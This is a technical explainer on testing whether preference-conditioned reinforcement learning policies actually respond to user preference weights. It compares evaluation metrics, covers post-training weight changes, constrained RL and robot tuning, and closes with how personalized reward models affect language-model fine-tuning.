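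An actor passes if its actions differ clearly between preferences in states where users would want different things, and fails if opposite preferences produce the same action distribution in every state. Averaging over all states can hide a real response, because most of a drive may be on straight, empty roads where every passenger wants the same thing, so the sample should include plenty of bends and junctions. Comparing preferences that are close together can also hide a response. In the three-action example, an ideal actor picks A at both $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, so the test should start with the most extreme preferences.

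Passing the test doesn't show that the policy's behaviour changes in the right direction. The car with the swapped weights would pass easily. Passing is also weak evidence when the actor was trained with D³PO's diversity term, which directly rewards different behaviour under different preferences.

### Sweeping the weights over whole episodes

To test whether outcomes follow the preference, the tester runs full episodes at many values of $w$, using the same starting states and random seeds each time, and records the return on every objective. Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the weights and the ranks of the returns, then measures how consistently an objective's return rises with its weight. A value of 1 means the two always rise together, −1 means one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

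For an ideal actor in the three-action example, a sweep over five preferences gives these values for the first objective:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Action | B | B | C | A | A |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank of return | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The products of the deviations from the average rank add up to 9, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the weights and 9 for the returns. The correlation is therefore

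$$\rho = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10 \times 9}} \approx 0.95.$$

It falls short of 1 only because two pairs of users get identical returns.

An actor that always picks C returns 0.6 every time, so its ranks have no variance and the correlation is undefined. The test code should count this as a failure, because skipping undefined values when averaging over objectives would leave out the objectives that the slider doesn't control.

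In most environments, returns vary a little by chance, so an actor that ignores the preference gets an arbitrary correlation instead of an undefined one. With only five preferences, that correlation can be high by chance. The five returns above can occur in 30 different orders, one of which gives a correlation of 0.95, so an actor that produced them in random order would match the ideal actor one time in 30.

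Rank correlation also ignores the size of the response. An actor whose returns rose from 0.600 to 0.604 in equal steps would score a perfect 1, higher than the ideal actor. The tester should report the range of returns alongside the correlation.

With three or more objectives, it matters how the other weights change during the sweep. Suppose an optimal actor returns $V$ under $w$, and returns $V'$ after the weight on objective $d$ rises by $s$ while the others stay the same. (Rescaling the weights to sum to one doesn't change which policy is best.) Because each return is the best for its own weights,

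$$w \cdot V \geq w \cdot V' \quad\text{and}\quad w \cdot V' + sV'_d \geq w \cdot V + sV_d.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $V'_d \geq V_d$. Raising one objective's weight while keeping the other weights in the same proportions therefore never lowers that objective's return under an optimal policy. If the proportions also change, they can affect the return too, so even an optimal actor may have a lower correlation.

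### What the standard metrics miss

Most multi-objective studies report hypervolume, sparsity or expected utility. These metrics describe the set of returns a policy produces but do not show which preference produced which return.

Hypervolume covers the space that the solutions dominate, down to a reference point that is worse than all of them. Expected utility, as noted earlier, credits each preference with the best return in the set:

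$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{V \in \mathcal{F}} w \cdot V\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of non-dominated returns. Cosine similarity does use the pairing, since it measures the angle between each $w$ and the return it produced. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The table shows these metrics for four actors in the three-action example. The reference point for hypervolume is −0.1 on both objectives, and the cosine is the average over the five preferences in the sweep.

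| Actor | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity | Utility users actually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the preference | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Has the two weights swapped | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Picks A, B and C at random (40%, 40%, 20%) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Always picks C | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The first three actors all produce the returns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) at some point, so they have the same hypervolume and expected utility. The swapped actor gives B to the users who want A, yet expected utility scores those users as if they had received A. The last column is expected utility computed without the maximum, using the return that each $w$ actually produced.

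Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at zero, it is 0.36 for all four actors, because A and B each score zero on one objective and add no area. Cosine similarity ranks the ideal actor first. But an actor that ignores the preference still gets 0.84, because returns and weights are never negative here and C lies in the middle of the range.

Lower sparsity normally counts as better because it means more trade-offs to choose from. With sparsity calculated from squared distances between neighbouring solutions, the ideal actor scores 0.52. An actor with only one solution may score zero, the best possible score, as the collapsed humanoid policies did earlier.

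### Three games and 30 preferences

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether these metrics can identify a controllable agent among trained ones. They compared plain PPO, which trains on a single reward, with two versions of multi-objective PPO (MOPPO), one that gives $w$ to both the actor and the critic and one that gives it to neither. Only the agent that receives $w$ can respond to a preference, so a useful metric should at least distinguish it from the other two.

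The agents play three video games, each with three objectives. In Tetris, they earn rewards for dropping pieces quickly, clearing several lines at once and rotating pieces. In Snake, 256 snakes share an arena, eat food and the remains of other snakes, and are penalized for collisions. The third game is a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), in which two teams of five try to gain experience, destroy towers and avoid dying.

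The researchers trained 30 agents with different random seeds for each method and game, and selected the best run by its performance in the game and its return under equal weights. They then evaluated the selected conditioned agent on 30 evenly spaced preferences. They averaged each return over 2,048 episodes in Tetris, 128 in MOBA and 4 in Snake.

| Game | Method | Hypervolume | Sparsity (×10⁻³) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
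|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO without $w$ | 0.118 | 0.0 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO with $w$ | 0.428 | 23.4 | 5.817 | 0.716 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 0.5 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| | MOPPO without $w$ | 0.310 | 0.4 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO with $w$ | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| MOBA | PPO | 1.330 | 0.4 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO without $w$ | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
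| | MOPPO with $w$ | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.690 | 0.848 |

Plain PPO has the highest hypervolume and expected utility in both Snake and MOBA, although its behavior cannot be controlled through preferences. Its performance in these games outweighs the advantage of offering a choice. In Tetris, the conditioned agent has the highest expected utility, but it is only 2% above the version without $w$, with a reported spread of about 3.8 around each value.

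Expected utility also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the researchers normalised returns for the other three metrics but not for this one. In MOBA, destroying a tower is worth 4.53 and a unit of experience is worth 0.00169. Objectives with large returns can therefore account for most of the score, even if the agent responds mainly to the weights on the others.

Sparsity distinguishes the conditioned agent from the other two in every game, but the usual interpretation ranks that agent worst. Sparsity also shows only that the returns are spread out, which would be equally true if the weights were in the wrong order.

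Rank correlation shows which parts of the preference work:

| Game | Objective | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines | 0.874 |
| | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.959 |
| | Eating food | −0.160 |
| | Eating remains | −0.655 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.737 |
| | Avoiding death | 0.520 |
| | Destroying towers | 0.056 |

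All of these correlations are significant at $p < 0.001$ except those for eating food and destroying towers. The two unconditioned agents have no entries because they receive no preference, so a correlation would be meaningless.

A user could make the Snake agent more careful, but raising the weight on remains would usually make it eat fewer of them. The three Snake correlations average 0.05, so reporting only the average would suggest that the agent hardly responds to the weights, even though one works well and another usually has the opposite of its intended effect.

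De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design in Snake. Eating remains earns 0.01 and eating food earns 0.1, so remains are worth more only if their weight is over ten times the weight on food. This could explain a weak response to the preference, but not a reversed one. If the actor is optimal and the environment is fixed, raising an objective's weight relative to the others can't lower the return on that objective. The reversal therefore suggests a training problem or an effect of the other snakes, whose behaviour also changes.

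The study doesn't test a conditioned critic with an unconditioned actor, because its baseline removes $w$ from both networks. A critic-only version could have different returns and training speed. The comparison also uses only one selected run per method and game. The p-values cover variation among the 30 preferences within that run, not whether another seed would produce the same correlations. Selecting runs by performance under equal weights might favour those that do well at the mean preference over those that respond strongly to $w$. In Tetris, the researchers tuned the settings for the conditioned version and reused them for the unconditioned one, which may have favoured the conditioned version.

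In another test, the preference changed in the middle of a Tetris game. For the first 500 steps, the weights were split equally between dropping pieces quickly and clearing lines. For the next 500, all the weight was on rotation, and the agent began to rotate pieces much more often. The rewards took a short time to shift because the network has a memory layer that carries information over from earlier steps. This was a single game without a numerical test, but it suggests that a tester who changes $w$ for only one step may underestimate a recurrent policy's response, because the memory still reflects the old preference.

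### Ordering scores and cosine terms

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, introduced a related measure called the ordering score. Their benchmark has 19 problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. To compute the score, they sweep each weight from 0 to 1, fill in the other weights at random, and record the sequence $J$ of returns on that objective. Each sweep scores

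$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{Spearman}(J, \mathrm{sorted}(J))\big),$$

and the ordering score is the average over all sweeps and objectives. A score of 1 means that the returns never fell as the weight rose, 0.5 means no association, and 0 means a complete reversal. Because the formula compares the returns with a sorted copy of themselves instead of with the weights, ties don't count against the actor. The ideal actor in the three-action example gets exactly 1.

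However, the published algorithm also assigns a score of 1 whenever all the returns in a sweep are equal. The actor that always picks C therefore gets a perfect score, as would any unconditioned actor in a deterministic environment. Random noise in the returns would lower the same actor's score to about 0.5. Anyone who uses the ordering score to detect a policy that ignores the preference should score sweeps with equal returns as 0.5 or report them separately.

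Despite this flaw, the ordering score can detect problems that hypervolume misses. On one problem with a randomly generated structure, PD-MORL, Basaklar and colleagues' method, reached 63% of the ideal hypervolume but an ordering score of only 0.53. Conditioned PPO reached 91% and 0.92. On a problem with sharp jumps in reward, PD-MORL had an ordering score of 0.99 but reached 19% of the ideal hypervolume. These figures are averages over five seeds, and Jiang and colleagues tuned PD-MORL less thoroughly than their own method.

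The two measures also gave conflicting results on a problem with 100 demands. Replacing a standard network with a graph network that uses attention raised the hypervolume from 3.3 to 12.9 million but lowered the ordering score from 0.88 to 0.68. The graph network found much better allocations but followed the weights less consistently, which neither measure would have shown alone.

Jiang and colleagues also report the proportion of a policy's solutions that none of its other solutions dominates. A policy can reach a high hypervolume with a few good solutions among many poor ones, so this proportion shows whether a user can rely on a single attempt. It doesn't measure whether the policy responds to the preference, since an actor that always picks C scores 100%.

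De las Heras Molins and colleagues cite PD-MORL as an earlier use of cosine similarity to measure controllability. But Basaklar and colleagues use the cosine in PD-MORL's training, to correct for objectives on different scales, and their main results report hypervolume and sparsity. In the earlier example of energy efficiency and latency, the weighted sum favoured the less efficient action. Multiplying each action's sum by the cosine between the weights and the action's values gives 0.68 for the efficient action and 0.13 for the other, so the method favours the efficient action.

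The best return for a preference often points in a different direction from the preference itself, so pulling them together can introduce a bias. To reduce it, Basaklar and colleagues first train on a few fixed preferences and use the resulting returns to adjust the directions. On a simulated hopping robot, this produced surprising results:

| Preference | Return on objective 1 | Return on objective 2 |
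|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1,778 | 4,971 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1,227 | 1,310 |
| (0, 1) | 3,533 | 3,165 |

For both objectives, putting all the weight on the objective produced a lower return than putting none on it, and both rank correlations are −0.5. Basaklar and colleagues describe these solutions as poor representatives of the Pareto front and suggest tuning the training settings. Three points from preliminary training are weak evidence about the final policy, which still reached a hypervolume of 18.8 million, compared with 20.2 million for the best earlier method. But they illustrate that a table of weights and returns can reveal a reversal that a hypervolume figure would not.

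### Shuffling the preferences

The most direct test of whether users benefit is to give the actor someone else's preference. The tester first runs a set of episodes with each user's own preference and scores each return with that user's weights. The tester then shuffles the preferences among the users and repeats the episodes, but still scores each return with the original user's weights.

If the actor uses the preference well, shuffling lowers the average utility. In the three-action example, an ideal actor drops from 0.76 to 0.52. An actor that always picks C stays at 0.60, and one that picks at random stays at 0.52. If the weights are in the wrong order, utility rises from 0.28 to 0.52, because the actor picks better actions for a user when given someone else's preference than when given the user's own.

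For linear weights, and if the preference has no connection to the starting state, the expected drop is

$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot V(\pi_w)] - \mathbb{E}[w]\cdot\mathbb{E}[V(\pi_w)] = \sum_d \mathrm{Cov}\big(w_d,\, V_d(\pi_w)\big).$$

Like the rank correlation, each term measures whether an objective's return rises with its weight, but it also accounts for the size of the rise. The actor whose return rose only from 0.600 to 0.604 had a perfect rank correlation. If its return on the second objective falls by the same amount, shuffling leaves its users worse off by less than 0.001 on average.

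The formula also lets the tester estimate the drop from the sweep by pairing the recorded returns with the wrong weights. Repeating this for many random pairings shows how often chance alone would match the utility of the correct pairing.

New episodes are still worth running if preferences and situations may be linked. In the earlier example with a flag in the state, an actor can earn 0.75 from the flag alone while ignoring its preference input. Re-pairing its recorded returns lowers utility to 0.50, which looks like a strong response to the preference. If the tester instead runs new episodes and shuffles only the preference input, utility stays at 0.75, which shows that the actor ignores that input. For the same reason, a driving test should use the same routes for every preference.

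If the test preferences are too similar, shuffling them may cause no drop even for a working actor. With $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the ideal actor always picks C, so shuffling changes nothing. The test preferences should cover the range that users can select.

A large drop, however, can overstate the benefit of conditioning. The ideal actor loses 0.24 when its preferences are shuffled, but the value gap is only 0.16. Shuffling makes the actor choose A for many users who want B, whereas an actor without the preference would choose C for everyone. To estimate the value gap without training a second policy, the tester can fix the preference input at its mean for every user. The ideal actor then picks C and earns 0.60, which gives the correct difference of 0.16. A real conditioned actor may perform poorly at the mean preference, so a separately trained unconditioned policy is a safer comparison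 if the team has the resources to train one.

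## Changing the weights after training

A new preference weight changes a finished system's behaviour only if it reaches a component that is still running. If the hypothetical car's team raises the comfort weight in its training code, cars already on the road will drive as before until the team trains and ships a new actor.

| Where the team changes the weight | Effect on the finished system |
|---|---|
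| Reward or loss | None until training resumes |
| Critic's input | None unless the system runs the critic in use |
| Unconditioned actor | None, because it has no input for the weight |
| Conditioned actor | The next action can change |

### Weights that change during training

During training, a new weight affects an unconditioned actor because it changes the reward. The effect depends on how long each weight lasts. In the three-action example, if $\lambda$ switches between 0.8 and 0.2 every episode, the updates average out and the actor settles on C. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.8 for long enough, the actor learns to pick A, and if it then stays at 0.2, the actor switches to B. The final network contains only the behaviour for the latest weight, and the team can't recover the earlier behaviour unless it saved a copy.

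Relearning the earlier behaviour can even be slower than starting again. Suppose the actor now picks B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each, and $\lambda$ returns to 0.8. The first policy-gradient step towards A is about 15 times smaller than for a new actor that picks all three equally often, because the current actor rarely picks A.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes an older remedy by Natarajan and Tadepalli. Whenever the weights change, the learner stores its current policy and that policy's return on each objective. It then applies the new weights to all the stored returns and continues training from the policy with the highest total. If A, B and C are stored and the new weights are (0.7, 0.3), the totals are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, so training would continue from A.

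Abels and colleagues handle changing weights with the conditioned Q-network described earlier. They also changed which experience the learner keeps. An ordinary memory of transitions fills up with behaviour that suited recent weights, which can distort training for other weights. Their version keeps whole episodes with very different returns, so that some experience remains relevant to any future weights.

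They tested this in a simulated mine, where the prices of two ores and fuel determine which of seven policies is best. Only the conditioned network both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt price changes and reached optimal policies when prices changed regularly. The more varied memory improved every algorithm they tested.

### Loss-conditional training

Supervised learning has the same problem when a loss combines several terms. An image compressor, for example, has to balance picture quality against file size, and training with fixed coefficients gives only one balance. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, 2020) proposed training a single model on a distribution of losses. In *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, Dosovitskiy (2020) describes how the code samples coefficients for each training example, gives them to the model and uses them to compute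 the loss. A user can choose the compression level after training by changing the coefficients the model receives. The same method gave a style-transfer model five adjustable coefficients.

In *Training over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability*, Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of using the coefficients only in the loss. They studied classifiers for data in which one class is rare, such as photographs of skin lesions, few of which are melanomas. The relative importance of avoiding missed melanomas and avoiding unnecessary biopsies may change after deployment, for example if a clinic has fewer resources for biopsies.

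For the test, they trained classifiers to separate cars from trucks, with 100 images of one class for every image of the other. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Vector scaling (VS) loss adjusts the scores for each class, and focal loss gives less weight to easy examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser that steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss.

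| Coefficients in training | VS loss | VS loss with SAM | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.918 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| Sampled, in the loss and the model | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.927 |
| Sampled, in the loss only | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |

With VS loss, sampling the coefficients without giving them to the model worked worse than keeping them fixed. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that their method's benefit comes from both the extra input and the randomness in training.

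The drop doesn't contradict the earlier result that an unconditioned model trains for the mean preference. That result implies that a fixed loss at the mean should do equally well, but it holds only when the loss is linear in its coefficients, and VS loss isn't. Averaging VS loss over many coefficients produces a different loss, which may not match any single setting. The fixed version also had an advantage because the researchers could pick the best of 16 settings.

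The gain from conditioning is less certain. The researchers evaluated each of 16 conditioned models at 20 input settings and reported the best result, so they chose from 320 results for the conditioned method and only 16 for the fixed one. Conditioning also did badly in some combinations, lowering the AUC from 0.895 to 0.650 on melanoma images with SAM and the same 100-to-1 imbalance.

It is easier to establish that the model can be adjusted after training. Lieberman and colleagues changed only the input coefficients of one conditioned melanoma classifier. Lowering one coefficient made the predicted probabilities more accurate but reduced AUC somewhat at the extreme settings. The model that used the coefficients only in its loss can't be adjusted this way because it doesn't take them as input.

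### Multipliers as inputs to the policy

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a minimum for some rewards, or a maximum for some costs, instead of choosing their weights. A common method gives each requirement a weight called a Lagrange multiplier and adjusts it during training. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c$ is the required average and $T_0$ is the number of steps between adjustments, the multiplier changes by

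$$\lambda \leftarrow \Big[\lambda - \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t}(r_t - c)\Big]_+ ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the bracket with a plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The multiplier rises while the agent falls short of the requirement and falls while the agent exceeds it.

If the multiplier enters only the reward, an unconditioned actor has to relearn its behaviour each time the multiplier changes. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) instead give the multiplier to the policy as part of its state. They train the policy on many multiplier values, then freeze its weights and keep updating the multipliers during deployment. Each update can change the policy's behaviour immediately without changing its weights.

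They use a monitoring task to explain why no fixed weights can replace this. An agent moves among three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from $R_1$ or $R_2$ it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible in $R_0$. If it chooses between its two available moves by coin flip, it spends a third of its time in each place, which meets these requirements exactly.

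Now give $R_0$ a weight of 1 and the other places fixed weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$:

- If both are below 1, the agent does best by returning to $R_0$ at every opportunity. It then spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two places.
- If the larger one is above 1, the agent does best by staying in that place forever.
- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so training has no reason to find the right one.

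The right policy is therefore optimal for one pair of weights, but every other policy is also optimal for that pair. This is an extreme case of the exact ties that Lu and colleagues described.

Changing the multipliers solves the problem by making the agent switch between behaviours. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $c = 1/3$, ten steps away from $R_1$ raise its multiplier by 0.167, and ten steps in $R_1$ lower it by 0.333. These changes balance when the agent spends a third of its time in $R_1$. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind, which its current location alone doesn't show.

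Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one and that its main reward comes close to the best possible. The proof assumes that the trained policy is optimal for every multiplier it receives, which a neural network can only approximate. The guarantee applies only to the whole sequence of actions, so the agent might stay in $R_1$ forever if the team stopped updating the multiplier and kept the policy for its latest value.

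The ordinary method, which updates the actor and the multiplier together, also met the requirements on average while it ran. But in one run the actor didn't change its behaviour until about 8,000 episodes after the multiplier crossed 1. With the multiplier as an input, the behaviour changed in the same episode. The two runs used very different step sizes, so the delays aren't directly comparable, but only the ordinary method needs time to relearn.

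In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs met these requirements with the frozen policy. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) develops a related approach that adds to the state a measure of how far the agent is ahead of or behind its constraints.

### What a team can do with a finished actor

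A team that has shipped an unconditioned actor can still serve new preferences, but each remedy has a cost:

| Remedy | Cost of each new weight | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | A full training run | Too slow for a slider |
| Fine-tune | Part of a training run | Overwrites the old behaviour unless the team keeps a copy |
| Keep one policy per weight | None if a stored policy is close enough | The set grows quickly with the number of objectives |
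| Train a conditioned actor | None after the first run | The first run is harder |
| Run the critic in use | Extra computation at every decision | The critic can choose only among the actor's proposals |

Retraining is reasonable if preferences change rarely, for example when a company revises the default style of its cars once a year. Fine-tuning can be faster when the new behaviour is similar to the old one, but an actor that has stopped trying an action may take a long time to rediscover it, as in the three-action example.

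In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy for each weight vector. Their actor receives only the state, and they cover the range of trade-offs by rerunning the algorithm for each vector in a chosen set. With weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 policies for two objectives and 8,008 for seven. At a day each, training the 8,008 policies one after another would take about 22 years.

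### Tuning a robot with a conditioned actor

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) trains a conditioned actor to make simulated characters and a two-legged robot imitate recorded human motion. Of its seven objectives, six measure how closely the character follows the recording, for example in joint angles and velocities, and one rewards smooth movement. Both the actor and the critic receive the objectives' weights, which the researchers draw at random for each episode.

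The actor was conditioned on preferences mainly to avoid retraining it each time the weights on conflicting rewards were adjusted. Differences between simulation and reality make the weights harder to tune. With equal weights, the real robot's joints shook much more during a dance than the simulated robot's. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the shaking without retraining.

For a double pirouette, the robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up enough spin, then a higher weight on smoothness to come out of the turn. The team found suitable weights in about a day of experiments on the robot. Training the policy had taken about five days, so tuning by retraining would have taken that long for every attempt.

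During training, the weights stayed the same within each episode, so the actor chose each action as if the current weights would last. The pirouette and the Tetris test show that changing the weights mid-episode can still work, but an actor trained this way won't necessarily prepare well for a change.

Alegre and colleagues also trained a second policy to choose the weights while the original actor stayed frozen. It reduced the average joint error from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees. This second policy trained much faster than the original, and its choices show which objectives matter at each point in a motion.

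Conditioning made the original training harder. Ordinary PPO with equal weights improved faster and still had a higher total reward when training ended, though the researchers expect longer training to narrow the gap. If a team will only ever use equal weights, the unconditioned policy therefore needs less training.

### Using the critic to choose actions

A critic can affect behaviour after training if the system keeps it and uses it to choose among the actor's proposals. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees et al., 2024) does this with robot policies that follow written instructions. At each step, the system samples several actions from a frozen policy, scores them with a separately trained critic and usually executes one with a high score. One critic improved five policies, and the paper reports an 82% improvement on real-world tasks.

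Their critic scores how well an action serves the instruction, but the same procedure could use preference weights instead. This would require an action-value critic that either takes $w$ as input or predicts a separate return for each objective, because PPO's usual state-value critic can't rank actions.

The result depends heavily on what the actor proposes. In the three-action example, if the actor proposes A 40% of the time, the probability that four draws contain A at least once is

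$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87.$$

If the actor always proposes C, extra draws don't help, because the critic has only C to choose from. The earlier 40/40/20 mixture earns only 0.52 on its own, but with four draws and an exact critic it earns about 0.73. That reverses the earlier ranking, since the compromise policy of always picking C still earns 0.60. A fully conditioned actor earns 0.76.

The SAC policy from the earlier example proposes A only 21% of the time, so four draws include it with probability 0.61 and sixteen with probability 0.98. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) gives some experimental evidence that more proposals help. Its frozen robot policy succeeded 60% of the time with four or eight proposals and 80% with sixteen. That early test covered only two tasks, and the system chose among the proposals partly by trying them in a simulator.

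A deterministic actor, as in TD3, proposes the same action every time it is in a given state. Adding random noise creates alternatives, but they will all be close to the original. If the actor outputs 0, the user wants +1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of four proposals will rarely reach even 0.2.

Methods that adjust the actor's probabilities have a similar limit. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) starts from a rule that multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its preference score, so an action with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score.

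Choosing the highest score also favours actions that the critic overrates. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) addresses this by scoring actions with several critics and lowering the score when they disagree. It also adds a bonus for actions that the frozen policy proposes often. When the critic is conditioned on preferences, this bonus would shift the choice back towards the average user's preferences. If the bonus is 0.1 times the logarithm of the SAC policy's probability for each action, C gains about 0.10 over A. A user with $\lambda = 0.65$ values A at 0.65 and C at 0.60, so the system would wrongly choose C.

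Even an exact critic, if its training data came from an unconditioned actor, estimates what will happen if that actor chooses every later action. It therefore corrects the behaviour only one step at a time. In the earlier two-step example, Y is worth 0.6 to every user, while X leads to a second choice that can earn 1. If the actor makes that second choice at random, the critic values X at 0.5, so the system picks Y. If it had picked X, the critic could have selected the action that earns 1 at the next step.

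With exact values, choosing the best proposal at every step never gives a user a lower expected return than the actor alone, but it can miss plans that need several coordinated choices, as this example shows. According to *ABI* (2026), a critic's ranking remains correct despite changes in later behaviour if the gap between two scores is larger than the possible error in that gap. Here the critic scores Y 0.1 higher than X, but better choices later would add 0.5 to the value of X, so the ranking is unreliable.

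Nakamoto and colleagues explain that the training method determines which later behaviour a critic's estimates are based on. Some methods estimate the value of the policy that collected the data, while others try to estimate the value of the best actions the data supports. Nakamoto and colleagues chose the second kind because their system uses the critic only once per decision. A critic that estimated the value of the best later actions for each preference would correctly value X at 1. If there were only a few possible actions, the system could score them all with this critic and wouldn't need the actor's proposals.

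## User-specific reward models and the language models they train

A language model can fail to respond to a user's preference for the same reason as the car whose slider has no effect. The developer usually has no slider setting for the preference and has to learn it from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to a prompt. A reward model is a network that learns from these comparisons to score answers. Fine-tuning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before fine-tuning. A user code is a vector that represents one user's tastes, so it plays the role of the preference $w$.

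The language model is the actor here. Developers normally stop using the reward model after training, so a user code given only to the reward model can't affect the answers people get.

### Two ways to average over users

Most reward models assume that the probability of a user preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

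where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a reward model with no information about the user simply fits the vote shares. If 70% of raters pick the short answer, the model predicts that any user will pick it with probability 70%.

Li and colleagues call this majority voting, although the model's scores also reflect the size of the majority. When users are evenly split between two answers, the model gives both the same score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. The shared reward model scores the two styles about equally, which helps neither user.

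Giving the user code $u$ to the reward model fixes this average, but a second one remains if the language model doesn't receive the code. Fine-tuning then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y,u)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy $\pi$ is the same for every user, so only the mean reward matters, as in the general derivation. Putting that mean into the standard solution, which Li and colleagues state for a single reward, gives

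$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\bar r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of $r(x,y,u)$ over the users who send prompt $x$. For a policy that receives the code, $r(x,y,u)$ replaces $\bar r$.

### Short answers and long answers

Suppose users disagree about length, and each gives a reward of +1 to the length they prefer and −1 to the other. The reference model writes short and long answers equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A policy that receives the user code gives each user their preferred length with probability

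$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.98.$$

Without the code, the policy's choice of length depends on how many users want each. If the two groups are the same size, both lengths have a mean reward of zero and the policy stays at 50/50. If 70% of users want short answers, the mean reward is +0.4 for short answers and −0.4 for long ones, and the policy gives every user a short answer 83% of the time.

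The table shows the average reward for each group in the 70/30 case, leaving out the penalty:

| Policy | Users who want short answers | Users who want long answers | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned without the user code | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned with the user code | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning without the code leaves the minority worse off than the reference model did, even though the reward model scores every answer correctly for every user.

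If the reward model doesn't receive the code either, the numbers change a little. Under the formula above, users with these rewards pick their preferred length 88% of the time, so short answers get 65% of the votes. The fine-tuned policy writes short answers 78% of the time. The reward model's prediction of 65% is 23 percentage points off for the majority and 53 points off for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the error for the minority grows with the size of the majority. With a 90/10 split, the minority's error would be 69 points.

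Averaging rewards and averaging votes can even favour opposite answers. Suppose the 30% of users who want long answers care much more, with rewards of +5 and −5. Averaging the rewards gives a policy that writes long answers 96% of the time. Averaging the votes gives a policy that writes short answers 72% of the time, because each vote counts once however strongly the user feels.

### Telling the two averages apart

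A tester can find where the preference gets lost by changing only the user code. The tester first scores the same two answers under different codes to see whether the difference between their scores changes, then generates new answers under each of those codes and measures whether they change, for example in length.

| Score differences change | Answers change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
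| No | No | The reward model doesn't receive the code or ignores it |
| Yes | No | The policy doesn't receive the code or ignores it |
| Yes | Yes | The preference reaches the answers, perhaps in the wrong direction |
| No | Yes | The policy responds to the code, but this reward model didn't teach it how |

The second row can't occur with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's implied reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so if the answer probabilities don't depend on the code, the differences in reward between answers can't either.

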